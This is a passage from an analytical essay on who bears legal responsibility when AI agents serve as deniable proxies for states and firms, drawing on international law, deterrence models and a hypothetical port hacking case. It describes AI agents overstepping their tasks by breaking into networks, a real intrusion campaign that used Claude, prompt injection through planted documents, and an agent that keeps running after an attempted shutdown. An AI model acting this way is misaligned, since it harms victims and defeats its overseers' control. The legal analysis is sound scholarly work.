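# Who is responsible when AI agents act as deniable proxies for states and firms

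## Principals, proxies and AI agents

A proxy is someone or something that acts for another party, the principal, while remaining formally separate from it. The principal may be a state, a firm or a person. States have long worked through rebels, mercenaries and hired hackers, and firms have similarly used contractors and intermediaries. Part of the attraction is deniability. The principal can disown what the proxy did, and either nobody can disprove the denial or disproving it does the principal little harm.

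AI agents, which are AI systems that pursue a goal through many actions with little human supervision, can now fill the same role. In 2025, China-linked groups used Claude, a language model made by the American company Anthropic, against foreign governments and critical infrastructure. *When AI Agents Attack* (Csernatoni and Pawlak, 2026) calls this the first large-scale AI-assisted operation on public record. A hired hacker is a person who took money, knew something about the job and may later talk, but with an AI agent there may be no such person between the principal and the harm. This creates a legal problem. *The Attribution of Cyber Operations to States in International Law* (Chen, Coco and colleagues, 2025), a report by Chinese and European lawyers, points out that automated systems can obscure the human agency on which state responsibility has traditionally rested.

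In law, an agent is someone who agrees to act on a principal's behalf and under the principal's control. Calling a program an "AI agent" does not make it an agent in this legal sense. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) quotes the standard summary of American agency law, which treats computer programs, at least for now, as "instrumentalities of the persons who use them". Some scholars dispute that view.

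### From a goal to an action

A language model on its own turns text into more text. To make an agent, a developer wraps the model in ordinary software, called scaffolding or a harness, and connects it to tools such as a web browser, a file system or an email account. *Towards the Harness of Embodied Agents* (2026), a paper on robots, describes the short loop at the core of this software and notes that coding agents use the same one. On each turn, the software gives the model the goal, any standing instructions and a record of what has happened so far. The model responds with its next action, known as a "tool call". The software carries out the call, adds the result to the record and repeats the loop. The task ends when the model replies without a tool call.

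A user might give an AI agent the goal "find out what our rival will bid for the contract". The agent may begin with a web search, read the rival's press releases, and find a mention of a file server. It may then try the server's address, find that it is password-protected, and try a password from an old leak, even though the user never told it to break in. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) includes this feature in its definition of an agent, in which the language model determines the actions, their order and their number while the task is under way. The significance of each step also depends on the steps before it. Sending an email is harmless unless, for example, the agent has just opened a confidential file and the email contains what was in it.

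How far an agent can stray depends on two settings, which IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's infocomm and media regulator, calls action-space and autonomy. Action-space is the range of things the agent can do, given its tools and permissions. Autonomy is its freedom to decide how to reach the goal. The two are separate, so an agent with access to every file in a company may still need a human's approval before it opens one. The deployer can also have the software log each action, and these logs may later be the best evidence of what the agent did and on whose instructions.

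In practice, users often have little control over what AI agents do. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 widely used agents as they stood at the end of 2025 and placed them on a five-level scale, from agents whose user directs the work to agents whose user only watches. Agents that operate a web browser were on the top two levels, and with some of them the user could not easily step in before the task ended. Staufer and colleagues warn that verbs like "choose" and "pursue" are shorthand for computation and do not imply that the software has a will.

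### Who stands around an agent

Four roles recur: the developer builds the model, the provider supplies access to it, the deployer puts the agent to work, and the user gives it a particular task. One body can hold several of these roles. For example, a ministry that rents a foreign company's model and runs its own agent on it is both deployer and user, but may know little about how the model works. IMDA adds separate roles for the firms that supply platforms, finished applications and tools. It advises deployers that they remain accountable for what their agents do, but this is management guidance, and a court would need another basis for deciding who must pay.

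The division of labour makes it hard to establish who is at fault. Nearly all the agents that Staufer and colleagues examined ran on one of three families of models (GPT, Claude or Gemini), so the company selling an agent had usually not built the model underlying it. They describe one business product, HubSpot's Breeze, as jointly created by the platform and its customer, neither of which fully controls or sees the other's contribution. Lawyers call this a "many hands" problem. *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), a policy brief from the European think tank Interface, argues that so many parties shape the finished agent that an injured person may be unable to prove that any one of them caused the harm. When agents hand tasks to other agents, even more parties are involved. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) leaves open whether responsibility should then lie with the agent's owner, the user who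 triggered it or the organisation that deployed it.

Outsiders may not even know that they are dealing with an AI. Staufer and colleagues found no documented practice of telling people this by default for 21 of the 30 agents in the index. The large number of agents also makes it harder to see who is behind them. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026, soon had more than 1.5 million agent accounts. Csernatoni and Pawlak report that about 17,000 human operators were behind these accounts, with an average of nearly ninety agents each.

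### The port case

A hypothetical case helps separate the legal questions. While a port operator is preparing a bid for a contract, an AI agent running on rented servers gets into its network and copies the confidential bid files. At first, the operator's security staff know only this much, and five different explanations could fit.

- Version A: a ministry of another state ordered the copying.
- Version B: the ministry told its own agent only to find out what the rival, meaning the port operator, would bid.
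- Version C: the ministry paid a contractor, and the contractor's agent copied the files.
- Version D: a competing firm was running its agent in a permitted test. The agent left the test and copied the files, though nobody had asked it to.
- Version E: nobody finds out who ran the agent.

The port operator loses the same files in all five versions. Unlike the other four, version E describes a failure to prove what happened, and any of those four could be true.

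### Three senses of attribution

People use "attribution" to mean three different things, which Chen and colleagues distinguish as technical, political and legal attribution. Technical attribution is the forensic work of finding out who did it. In Version A, investigators trace the copying to a rented server, and the account that paid for the server to an office in the ministry. Political attribution occurs when the port operator's government then announces that the ministry was behind the theft. Legal attribution occurs when international law treats the copying as an act of the ministry's state.

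Any of these can happen without the others. A government may know who is responsible and keep quiet, or it may name a culprit based on intelligence it never releases. Canada's official position is that states have no duty to publish the basis for an attribution, according to the collection kept by CCDCOE, a NATO-accredited cyber defence centre in Tallinn. But Chen and colleagues stress that political attribution cannot by itself justify countermeasures, the otherwise unlawful steps that a wronged state may take in reply. Countermeasures require a wrongful act that is legally attributable to the other state.

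Technical attribution can also stop partway. *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents* distinguishes the machine an attack came from, the perpetrator who launched it (often a person at a keyboard) and the adversary ultimately responsible. In Version C, where the ministry hired a contractor, investigators might identify the server and the contractor but never reach the ministry. Version D has a more unusual gap between person and attack, because the person at the competing firm who started the agent never directed it at the port.

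### Attribution, breach and the duty to pay

Legal attribution establishes only one of the two conditions for a state's responsibility. The main text on state responsibility is a set of articles drawn up by the International Law Commission (2001), the United Nations body charged with codifying international law. Under Article 2, a state commits a wrongful act when conduct is attributable to it and breaches one of its international obligations.

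Version A shows why the second condition, breach, matters. Attribution is easy once the evidence is in, because a ministry is an organ of the state. Breach is harder to establish, because many international lawyers hold that spying in peacetime breaks no general rule of international law, although the means a spy uses may break one. The articles do not resolve that dispute, because they do not list what states may not do. According to the United Nations commentary, they provide the framework for deciding whether a state has breached its obligations and what legal consequences follow; the obligations themselves come from treaties and custom. A state may also breach a duty of its own by failing to act against an attack from its territory, even if the attack itself is not attributable to it.

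A wrongful act has legal consequences, including reparation, but compensation may also be due when no wrongful act has occurred. Article 27 leaves open whether a state must compensate for material loss when an excuse such as necessity means its conduct was not wrongful. Domestic law goes further with strict liability. Interface gives the example of a dog bite, for which the owner must pay even after taking every reasonable precaution.

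Three bodies of law can apply to the same theft of files. Under state responsibility, a state answers, chiefly to other states, for breaking international law. Civil liability is a duty under domestic law to compensate someone for a loss one has caused them, under a contract or, where there is none, under tort law. Criminal liability exposes a person, and in many countries a firm, to punishment for an offence, usually only on proof of a guilty state of mind.

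A test that judges developed in one of these fields may not work in another. When the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia adopted a looser standard for a state's control over an armed group, the International Law Commission pointed out that the tribunal was dealing with the criminal responsibility of individuals, not the responsibility of states. AI has no legal personality in English law. A group of English lawyers started from this premise in a 2026 draft statement on AI harms, which the law firm HSF Kramer summarised in *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce consults on draft legal statement on liability*. The port operator therefore cannot sue the agent and has to find a person, firm or state to sue instead.

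### Four denials

A principal under suspicion has four things to say, and an answer that defeats one of them may leave the next untouched.

In Version A, the ministry would falsely say, "The agent was not ours." That is a claim of fact, so the reply has to come from evidence such as payment records, server accounts and the agent's own logs. No legal doctrine can make up for missing evidence, and if the evidence is good enough, there is little left to argue about attribution.

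In Version C, the ministry can truthfully say that someone else ran the agent, because the contractor did. Its responsibility then depends on its relationship with the contractor. For a state, the International Court of Justice requires effective control, meaning that the state directed or controlled the specific operation in which the wrong occurred. Funding alone is not enough, and the International Law Commission records the court's view that general dependence and support do not make a group's conduct the state's own. For a firm, the nearest equivalent is vicarious liability, which makes one party liable for another's wrong because of their relationship, even if the first party was not at fault.

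The competing firm in Version D would say "it acted on its own", which concedes that the agent was the firm's and that the firm had started it. The dispute is over whether the law should count an act that nobody requested as the firm's act and, if not, whether the firm was careless in running the test. Carelessness depends largely on what a reasonable person would have foreseen. Interface sees a real obstacle for claimants here, because the more freely an agent acts, the easier it is for a defendant to call the result unforeseeable. That argument is weaker when a firm knows its agents are unpredictable, because it has then foreseen that they might do something unexpected, even if it did not foresee this port and these files.

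The ministry's defence in Version B, "We gave it a lawful goal", is probably the hardest of the four to answer. The ministry admits that the agent and the instruction were its own, but says that finding out a rival's bid is a legitimate goal, which analysts pursue every day using public sources. Answering this defence requires knowing what the officials expected the agent to do, which tools and permissions they gave it, and whether anybody looked at the logs while it was working. Confining the agent to a news archive would support the ministry's story, but giving it hacking tools with no approval step would not.

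A principal can also use the denials one after another. The ministry may first say that the agent was not its own. If investigators trace the server, it may say that a contractor was in charge, and if they find the contract, that the contract asked only for lawful market research. Each new denial concedes one fact and disputes another, so the port operator may need server records at one stage and proof of what officials knew at another. In Version E, the operator has no one to accuse, so nobody has to deny anything.

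## What deniability is and why principals want it

A principal has plausible deniability when other people could believe its denial. In 1948 the US National Security Council wrote plausible deniability into the definition of covert operations, requiring that "if uncovered the US Government can plausibly disclaim any responsibility for them". Cormac and Aldrich (2018), in *Grey is the new black*, trace the classic idea to that document but argue that few of the operations governments later ran fitted it.

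Deniability differs from secrecy because the act itself can be public. An assassination becomes public as soon as someone finds the body, and only the sponsor stays hidden. Sometimes even the sponsor is known. Cormac and Aldrich therefore distinguish whether the sponsor's role is visible from whether the sponsor admits it. A sponsor has plausible deniability in the textbook sense when its role is neither visible nor admitted. When everyone can see the role but the sponsor still doesn't admit it, the result is an open secret, or "implausible deniability". American aid to the Afghan resistance in the 1980s is one example. President Reagan hinted at it in public, and senators toured the border region.

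By 1964, British officials distinguished "untraceable" operations from "deniable" ones. In an untraceable operation, nobody could prove Britain's part, and ideally nobody would suspect it. A deniable operation might leave arguable evidence of British involvement, but it would still be politically feasible for ministers to deny it in Parliament or at the United Nations.

Governments have several reasons to keep up a denial that few people believe. Austin Carson's *Secret Wars* (2018) emphasises the danger of escalation. During the Korean War, Soviet pilots secretly flew against American aircraft. Washington knew and kept quiet, because admitting it would have created pressure at home to widen the war. Governments can also use an open secret to send a message. Cormac and Aldrich describe how Lord Carrington, the British foreign secretary, refused to deny that Britain was arming the Afghan resistance,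 since a denial would have taken pressure off Moscow. But the message does not always get through. British special forces raids against Indonesia in the 1960s had little deterrent effect, partly because the Indonesian army's own communications were poor.

Sukin and Hedgecock (2026), in *Implausible Deniability and Escalation in the Gray Zone*, make the same distinction in terms of evidence. Uncertainty is a lack of confidence about who attacked, whereas deniability is a political condition that can exist even when confidence is high. In Version A of the port case, the port operator's government might be sure that the ministry ordered the theft but unable to publish its proof without revealing how it monitors the ministry's network. At least those audiences inclined to believe the ministry would then still accept its denial.

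A denial can also protect a person inside the organisation. *Revisiting plausible deniability* (Poznansky, 2022) distinguishes a "state model", in which a state denies an operation to outsiders, from a version in which subordinates shield the chief executive from blame. The executive's protection weakened in the United States after the 1970s, when Congress required the president to report covert actions. A company director who prefers not to know how a contractor obtains its information wants the same protection. Experiments on delegating to AI suggest that giving the AI a vaguely worded goal can provide some of it.

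### What a sponsor gains and gives up

Economists speak of a principal-agent problem when one party hires another whose motives and effort it cannot fully observe. (The "agent" in that phrase is the proxy, which need not be a machine.) Daniel Byman and Sarah Kreps applied the idea to state-sponsored terrorism in *Agents of Destruction?* (2010), and Idean Salehyan to rebel groups in *The Delegation of War to Rebel Organizations* (2010). A sponsor saves its own soldiers and money, gains people who know the terrain, and can disown them if things go badly. But it loses some control of its foreign policy, because the proxy has its own aims.

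A sponsor has difficulty choosing a proxy because every candidate will profess loyalty and competence. After hiring one, it cannot easily see whether the proxy is using the weapons as agreed. The sponsor's remedies resemble an employer's, except that it cannot realistically sue. It can pick a group that shares its goals, send advisers to watch it, pay in instalments and cut off supplies after disobedience.

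Most of these remedies work against deniability. Advisers can become witnesses, and instalments leave a payment record. A sponsor that keeps its distance leaves fewer traces, but it may not learn of a massacre by its proxy until the news reports it. AI agents change this trade-off, which explains much of their appeal as proxies and much of their risk.

Idean Salehyan, David Siroky and Reed Wood looked for the effects of weak control in *External Rebel Sponsorship and Civilian Abuse* (2014). They reasoned that rebels who depend on villagers for food and shelter have a motive to treat them decently, and that foreign money removes it. They combined data on foreign support for rebel groups with data on deliberate violence against civilians. Groups with foreign backing tended to be more abusive. Democracies with strong human rights lobbies had more reason to restrain the groups they funded, and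 those groups were less abusive than groups with other backers. Abuse was worse when a group had several sponsors, since no one sponsor could impose discipline. States choose whom to fund, so some of the pattern may reflect which groups attract which backers. Still, the results suggest that a sponsor can influence how a proxy behaves without ordering any particular act.

Relations between states and hackers vary more than the single word "proxy" suggests, and *‘Proxies’ and Cyberspace* (2016) points out that the term has no clear meaning in this field. Tim Maurer's book *Cyber Mercenaries* (2018) offers three categories:

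- **Delegation:** the state hires hackers for a task and keeps them under fairly tight control.
- **Orchestration:** the state gives money, tools or encouragement to hackers who already share its outlook, and leaves the details to them.
- **Sanctioning:** the state knows what hackers on its territory are doing and lets them continue because it benefits. (The word here means permitting, not punishing.)

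As principals move from delegation to sanctioning, they have less control over their proxies but can deny involvement more easily. Legal thresholds make the looser arrangements more attractive. According to Chatham House, the law attributes a proxy's conduct to a state only when the state has a high degree of control over it, so groups such as Russia's cyber proxies operate in what some call a "normative safe zone".

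### When deterrence fails

Deniability can also weaken deterrence by making blame less likely. Suppose that stealing the port's files is worth 10 to the ministry and that retaliation would mean a loss of 40. If the chance of being blamed is 0.5, the expected loss is 0.5 × 40 = 20, which exceeds 10, so the ministry holds back. If a proxy lowers the chance to 0.2, the expected loss falls to 8 and the theft becomes worthwhile. The theft is worthwhile at any chance below 0.25, so the ministry doesn't have to eliminate the risk of blame.

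The calculation assumes a single suspect. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (2020), by Sandeep Baliga, Ethan Bueno de Mesquita and Alexander Wolitzky, instead presents a mathematical model in which any of several parties may attack, and the victim sees only an unreliable signal of who did it. Because the victim wants to punish only the guilty party, each suspect's choice affects the others' choices, even if they never communicate.

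In a simplified example, two states, A and B, are equally likely to have robbed the port, and retaliation falls on each in proportion to the suspicion against it. Each faces an expected loss from retaliation of 0.5 × 40 = 20, so neither attacks. Then A becomes more aggressive, until any given intrusion is four times as likely to be A's work as B's. A's share of the suspicion rises to 0.8 and B's falls to 0.2. B's expected loss is now only 0.2 × 40 = 8, so B starts attacking too.

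The model implies that some improvements in attribution weaken deterrence. Detecting more attacks that are hard to attribute can have this effect, and so can pursuing certainty. Suppose a victim would have retaliated on moderately strong evidence, and a new forensic test turns some of those cases into near-proof but leaves the others weaker than before. The victim may now not retaliate in the weaker cases, and an attacker can count on that. Other improvements, such as reducing false alarms, strengthen deterrence.

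AI agents probably lengthen the list of suspects. When only a few intelligence services had the staff for a long and complicated intrusion, the skill involved was a clue to who did it. If a small firm can do similar work with a rented server and a capable model, skill becomes a weaker clue and each suspect's share of the blame shrinks. In Version E of the port case, where nobody finds out who ran the agent, the ministry would be one of many suspects.

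### Whether denial spares the sponsor

All this depends on victims holding back when they are unsure or when the suspect denies involvement. Justin Canfil disputes this in *The Illogic of Plausible Deniability* (2022), arguing that proxy conflict in cyberspace may no longer be worthwhile. A victim can hold a sponsor to account without the proof a criminal court would require.

Sukin and Hedgecock tested 735 cadets at West Point, the US Military Academy, to see how denial affects the wish to retaliate. Each cadet read about an attack in Somalia with casualties among four American soldiers and eight Somali civilians. The researchers randomly varied whether it was a cyberattack or an armed attack, and whether the attacker was Iran's army, an insurgent group sponsored by Iran, or an insurgent group with no named sponsor. The cadets then chose a response and a target. They were more likely to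 escalate after the more deniable attacks, meaning using more visible force or targeting the sponsor instead of the proxy, but they chose milder responses than they did for open attacks.

The first finding may partly reflect how the study measured escalation. An armed attack by Iran's own army was already at the top of both scales, so there was little room to escalate above it, but there was plenty above a cyberattack by insurgents. Cadets are also more hawkish than civilians, and those in the study were responding to casualties rather than stolen files. The second finding is easier to apply to other settings, and it fits earlier experiments by Scott Williamson, which Sukin and Hedgecock summarise. In those experiments, people blamed a sponsor less when it had worked through a proxy, but they were no less supportive of force against the proxy.

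When the description named no sponsor, 58% of the cadets who read it still guessed that a state was behind the group. Of 245 cadets, 44 picked Iran, 29 China and 20 Russia, though nothing in the description pointed to any of them. Denial spread the blame across several states, so most of those guesses had to be wrong.

So Canfil's objection weakens the simplest version of the deterrence argument without refuting it. Deniability can benefit a sponsor even if it doesn't make a response less likely, provided that it makes the response less severe. Suppose the chance of retaliation rises from 0.5 to 0.6, while the loss it would cause the ministry falls from 40 to 15. The expected loss is then 9, and the theft is still worthwhile. To deter a sponsor, a victim must be willing to impose a serious penalty as well as name a culprit.

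### The contractor behind QScan and QTRouter

A case from August 2026 shows how this works with human proxies. The US Justice Department (2026) announced that it had seized, with court permission, the internet domains behind two hacking platforms, QScan and QTRouter. It attributed both to QTFY, a group employed by a private Chinese company, Nanjing Xinjiuwei Network Technology. The group's targets included NASA, the Federal Reserve and the US Senate.

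QScan searched the internet for vulnerable equipment and tried to break into it. QTRouter passed the attackers' traffic through hijacked home devices and rented servers, so an operation run from China could appear to come from near the victim. This gave the Chinese government two layers of cover. The network hid where an attack came from, and investigators who got past it would find a private company.

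They did get past it, but slowly. According to The Bureau, a Canadian news site that reported on the FBI's sworn statement, the investigation began in August 2019, when someone twice tried and failed to break into a NASA server. Subscriber records for the internet address led to a man in Changsha and two Gmail accounts. Search warrants served on Google uncovered five connected accounts, and shared recovery addresses and tracking cookies showed that the same user was opening several of them. Later, in February 2022, someone paid $85.70 through PayPal, with a Chinese bank card, to register one of the domains that the government seized.

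Other evidence links the company to the state. The Bureau reports that the FBI found payments to the company from the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence service. *China-Linked Hacking Group QTFY Targets Military and Critical Infrastructure* (2026), an advisory issued on the day of the seizure by the FBI, the NSA and the US military's Cyber National Mission Force (CNMF), adds that traces of internet traffic indicate that Chinese government personnel in four places used QTRouter themselves. This is the American government's account, given in support of a seizure, and no defendant has tested it at trial. It makes a strong case that the ministry was a customer, but it would take more evidence to show that the ministry ordered the attempt on NASA.

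The company also shows the loss of control that principal-agent theory predicts. Its hackers included former soldiers who used their contacts to win government contracts, which in Maurer's terms is delegation. But according to the advisory, they also bought and sold hacking tools, and access to victims' networks, on a freelance market. *US takes down alleged Chinese hacking tools* (Greig, 2026) reports the FBI's statement that the group had customers outside the Chinese government. These sales look more like sanctioning. A contractor that sells access to any buyer creates risks its sponsor never chose, but it also lets the sponsor say that another customer might have been responsible.

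Exposure seems to have done the principal little harm. The seizure disabled both platforms, because their code depended on the seized domains. But Uren (2026), in *China's Private-Sector Botnets Are Worth Disrupting*, counts this as the third such Chinese botnet (a network of hijacked devices) that the United States has disrupted since December 2023, and expects Beijing to keep building them because they are so useful. After the first disruption, a sister network more than doubled in size. In the deterrence sum, the chance of being blamed eventually came close to 1, but the harm from blame never came near 40.

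### An AI agent in the contractor's place

Suppose the ministry uses an AI agent for the work it used to buy from the contractor. Most obviously, nobody can arrest an agent, charge it or offer it a lighter sentence for naming its employer. Human proxies face all three. In 2025 the Justice Department charged twelve Chinese nationals over a similar business, including employees of the hacking company i-Soon and two officers of the Ministry of Public Security. Even if none of them reaches an American courtroom, each has to think about where to travel and whom to trust.

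An agent also has no reputation to build. The people at Nanjing Xinjiuwei put the letters "QT" on their products, their email accounts and the domain names they attacked from, which made their operations easier to link. And an agent does not sell stolen access on the side unless somebody sets it up to do so. But it may misread a goal, or pursue the right goal by means its principal would have forbidden. If that draws attention to a theft, the ministry that wanted it kept quiet could have to explain it.

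These differences matter less than they seem to. In the published account of the QTFY investigation, the case rests on a trail of accounts, cookies, bank cards and rented servers, with no insider defecting or testifying. A ministry running an AI agent needs most of these things too, since someone still has to rent the server and pay for it.

Agents have a clearer advantage in being easy to copy, though large-scale automation is not new. QScan handled more than two million scanning and break-in tasks on a single day in 2024. Lee (2026), in *Dark models*, describes it as industrial reconnaissance that human engineers built before anyone thought of giving the job to an AI agent. An agent can add the work that follows the scan, such as deciding which of a thousand exposed systems is worth entering and what to do once inside. A contractor has to hire and train people for that work, and each new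 employee is another person who knows about the operation. Running a second copy of an agent takes computing power but doesn't require telling anyone else.

Copying also creates a risk for the principal. If each theft has a separate 0.2 chance of exposure, the chance that at least one of ten thefts is exposed is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. Ten copies that share a server, a payment account and a set of instructions may all be exposed together. A principal can accept that risk when the penalty for a whole campaign is no heavier than the penalty for one theft, and the history of these botnets suggests that the penalty for a campaign often isn't much heavier.

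The agent's logs could be more damaging to the principal than a talkative employee, who may forget or bargain. If the agent runs on a commercial model, the provider may have its own copy, beyond the principal's reach. Anthropic's disclosure of the 2025 intrusions that used Claude shows that a provider can notice what its customers are doing and make it public. A principal can try to avoid this by choosing another model. Lee argues that attacks using Chinese models are harder to trace because the companies behind them do not report criminal misuse. A ministry that runs an open model on its own machines need not leave any logs with a provider. The choice of model may therefore indicate how much the principal cared about leaving evidence, although people also choose the same models for their low prices and weaker safeguards.

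A ministry that replaces a contractor with its own AI agent also loses a scapegoat. A company in Nanjing is useful to a ministry partly because it is a separate business with other customers and its own reasons for breaking into networks. A ministry that runs its own agent shares the secret with fewer people, but if investigators reach its servers, it can no longer say that someone else was in charge and has to claim that the agent acted on its own. Antunes, in *Artificial intelligence as a new actor of international security*, warns that states may use "autonomous" systems this way to escape responsibility, as they have used private military companies.

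A ministry could also use both layers by hiring a contractor that runs agents, as in Version C. It would then have two possible denials, but also two sets of records that might expose its role.

### Real accidents and false ones

The excuse that "it acted on its own" was weak when software did only what its programmers had written. It is stronger now because AI agents sometimes do things nobody told them to do, as in the incident involving OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Each real accident makes later claims of accident easier to believe, even when they are false.

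A claim of accident is more believable when real accidents are more common. Suppose AI agents carry out a hundred intrusions, and the agent's owner calls each one an accident. If two of them really were, a listener who knows nothing else should give any one claim a 2% chance of being true. If thirty were, the chance is 30%, which may be enough to make an ally hesitate over sanctions even though the claim is still more likely false than true. The excuse works by reducing the penalty, even though it doesn't hide who owned the agent. The West Point experiment suggests that much of the value of a denial comes from reducing the penalty.

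However, an honest owner can do things that would be damaging for a dishonest one. It can tell the victim before anyone asks, return or delete the files, and hand over the agent's complete logs. Suppose that nine in ten honest owners hand over their logs, but only one in ten liars do. Three of the thirty honest owners and sixty-three of the seventy liars would then refuse. A claim of accident would have less than a 5% chance of being true if the owner refused, and about a 79% chance if the owner handed over the logs.

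These figures are invented, and the result depends on logs being hard to fake, so a copy held by an independent provider is better evidence than one from the ministry's own server. It also depends on innocent owners having no reason to withhold their logs. A firm whose agent strayed during a test may refuse to open its logs because they contain trade secrets or because its lawyers fear a negligence claim. A ministry can always cite national security. If innocent owners often refuse for such reasons, a guilty one can refuse too without drawing much suspicion.

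What the agent took is also evidence. An agent that leaves a test by accident has no particular reason to end up with the one set of files its owner could use. The competing firm in Version D wanted the same contract as the port operator, so it would have a harder time with this excuse than a firm in an unrelated trade. The excuse is also weaker the second time, because another accident with the same tools and no closer supervision begins to look like a risk the owner chose to take.

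## Is an AI agent a tool or an actor?

A ministry or firm that says its AI agent "acted on its own" may be telling the truth, but that helps as a legal defence only if the law treats the agent as an actor in its own right, like an employee or a hired hacker. If the agent is a tool, like a car or a crowbar, its owner is still responsible for what it did.

Some criminal lawyers think that machines can act. Gabriel Hallevy counts any movement of a machine as an act, even when a person is steering it by remote control. *Who Acts When Autonomous Weapons Strike* (Gaeta, 2024) describes his theory and rejects it. On the traditional view, an act is a bodily movement that a person wills, so no machine can perform one. In practice, prosecutors have charged the human. Gaeta gives the example of a Tesla driver convicted over a 2019 crash near Los Angeles that killed two people. Autopilot was on, but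 this apparently made no difference, because the driver still had a duty to watch the road.

### Organs, delegated authority and disobedience

The law of state responsibility also begins with people and institutions. Under Article 4 of the International Law Commission's 2001 articles, the conduct of any state organ is an act of the state, whatever the organ's rank or function. An organ is a person or body that has that status under the state's own law, such as a minister, a tax office, a soldier or a town council.

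Article 5 covers people and bodies that are not state organs but have legal power to exercise governmental authority. The Commission's commentary mentions private security firms that guard prisons and airlines that carry out immigration checks. The state is responsible for their conduct only when they are using that authority. If an airline used an AI agent for its immigration checks and the agent wrongly turned passengers away, the state would be responsible. If the airline's agent broke into a competitor's network to look at ticket prices, Article 5 would not apply. It would also not usually apply to a hacking company just because the company had a contract with a ministry, since the law would have to give the company public authority.

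Under Article 7, a state remains responsible when an organ or an Article 5 body acts in its official capacity but exceeds its authority or ignores instructions. In the *Youmans* case of 1926, a claims commission held Mexico responsible after soldiers it had sent to protect three Americans from a mob opened fire on the Americans' house instead. The commission reasoned that soldiers who loot or injure people are always disobeying some rule, so a state that could plead disobedience would never be liable for them. Article 7 does not cover purely private acts, such as a burglary that an off-duty official commits for personal gain.

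### The instrument argument

None of these articles mentions software. The case for applying them to an AI agent can be set out in four steps:

1. A state acts only through its organs and the other people and bodies whose conduct the law counts as its own.
2. An AI agent is not a person or an organ.
3. What an organ does by means of a thing is the organ's own conduct.
4. Therefore, what an agent does while an organ is using it is the state's conduct, even if nobody foresaw it.

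It is uncontroversial that the law can attribute to a state only what individuals do or fail to do. Roberto Ago, who prepared the Commission's early drafts, explained that a state "is not physically capable of conduct".

The second step describes the law as it stands. A state could conceivably pass a law making a piece of software a state organ, since Article 4 refers to a "person or entity". That would not help the state deny anything, because the software's acts would then be the state's own under Article 4, without the other steps.

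Most of the disagreement is about the third step, which seems obvious for ordinary weapons. If an army fires a missile and a fault sends it into a village, the army has still attacked, and nobody suggests that the missile acted independently. Gaeta argues that the same holds for weapons that use AI to find and strike targets, because an attack by members of the armed forces is the state's whatever weapon they use and whether or not it works as intended. Samuli Haataja has taken a similar approach to autonomous cyber tools.

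Gaeta's examples come from war, where the law is especially strict. A 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions makes a party to a conflict responsible for "all acts committed by persons forming part of its armed forces", and some scholars read this as covering even private acts. That rule doesn't cover a ministry spying in peacetime, but Gaeta's main argument rests on Article 4, which applies equally to ministries and armies.

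The rule on disobedience, Article 7, indirectly supports the argument. It covers people and institutions, so an AI agent cannot "exceed its authority" in the article's sense. But a state answers for a soldier who chooses to defy orders, and it would be odd if the same state could escape responsibility for a program that strays from its instructions. The program has no private capacity, so only the official running it can act privately, for example by using the ministry's agent to steal a bid and sell it.

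In Version A of the port case, the agent makes no difference to attribution, because ministry officials decided to copy the files and used software to do it. Version B is harder, because the ministry told its agent only to find out what the port operator would bid. On the instrument argument, the copying is still the ministry's conduct, because officials were using the agent for official work when it broke in. It doesn't matter that none of them had thought of breaking in. The ministry can still argue that its goal was lawful, but that defence concerns whether it did wrong, which is considered after attribution.

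### Whether a human has to choose the act

An obvious reply is that no human chose to copy anything in Version B. Boutin takes this problem seriously in *State responsibility in relation to military applications of artificial intelligence*, which argues, according to Gaeta, that attribution depends on human conduct and that this conduct must have caused the breach of international law.

Boutin then goes through four situations. If an operator directly controls the system, the operator's conduct links the state to the breach. If the system runs by itself but the operator can override it, the link is through the commanders and politicians who authorised it and set its limits. If the system only gives advice, an operator may in practice find the advice hard to reject, so the link is again through those who chose to use the system. But if the system runs and no one can intervene, Boutin considers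 the human connection too weak. Boutin proposes treating the system in that case as if it were acting under the state's direction or control, the test that Article 8 applies to private persons.

Gaeta responds first that Boutin's four situations are inconsistent. If the decision to deploy a system is enough of a link when an operator has a nominal power to override it, the same decision should be enough when the operator has no such power. Gaeta also argues that the Commission deliberately left causation out of attribution. Ago described attribution as a legal operation that has "nothing to do with a link of natural causality", and the Commission's commentary adopts that view. An official's conduct is attributed to the state because the official was performing a state function. Whether the conduct caused a particular harm may matter under another rule, but it does not affect attribution.

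Gaeta has the better reading of the articles. Boutin usually reaches the same result, but which article applies matters a great deal to a ministry with a runaway agent. Under Article 8 the ministry could argue that it didn't control the agent, whereas under Article 4 it would have to show that its officials weren't using the agent at all.

### Agents that escape control

A more radical objection is that a sufficiently autonomous system is no longer anyone's instrument. The international lawyer Jaemin Lee suggests that such systems may be beyond the control on which responsibility depends. Alessandro Guarino similarly asked in 2013 whether a state should answer for a cyber operation if an autonomous agent exceeded its task and did something that counted as a use of force. Guarino suggested recognising such programs as state agents in their own right and marking their code with a signature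 or watermark. A state that wanted to deny an operation could simply leave the mark off.

Article 4 attributes an organ's conduct to the state regardless of how well the organ controls its equipment. Loss of control matters instead as an excuse under Article 23, which applies when an irresistible force, or an unforeseen event beyond the state's control, makes it materially impossible to meet an obligation. A state can't use this excuse if its own conduct helped cause the situation or if it accepted the risk. A ministry that gives an agent hacking tools and open internet access will have trouble on both counts. Gaeta also doubts that a state whose autonomous weapon hit the wrong target could easily meet these conditions.

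If enough autonomy broke the link to the state, the law would also reward carelessness, because a ministry could gain protection by removing the approval step and letting the agent run unsupervised. Gaeta warns that states could blame prohibited attacks on software that nobody can explain, and regards even the possibility as unacceptable. This is an argument about what the law ought to be, but it carries some weight in interpreting the articles because they do not clearly require the opposite result.

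Still, the instrument argument works only if a state organ is using the agent at the time, and sometimes that will be in doubt. If a criminal gang steals a copy of the ministry's agent and runs it, the gang is the user, just as a thief is responsible for what they do with a stolen police rifle. It is harder to say who is using the agent if the ministry sends it to read public documents and a stranger has hidden instructions in one of them that redirect it to the port's server. The ministry started the agent and is still running it, but the stranger picked the target. The soldier comparison doesn't settle this, because a soldier who takes a bribe is still a soldier, but the agent may be more like a hijacked aircraft, which is no longer doing its owner's work. An agent that keeps running on someone else's machine after the ministry has tried to shut it down raises a similar doubt. In these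 cases the ministry would have a plausible argument that it was not the user, but it would have to prove the theft, the planted text or the failed shutdown, rather than just claim that AI is unpredictable.

### Conduct that breaks no rule
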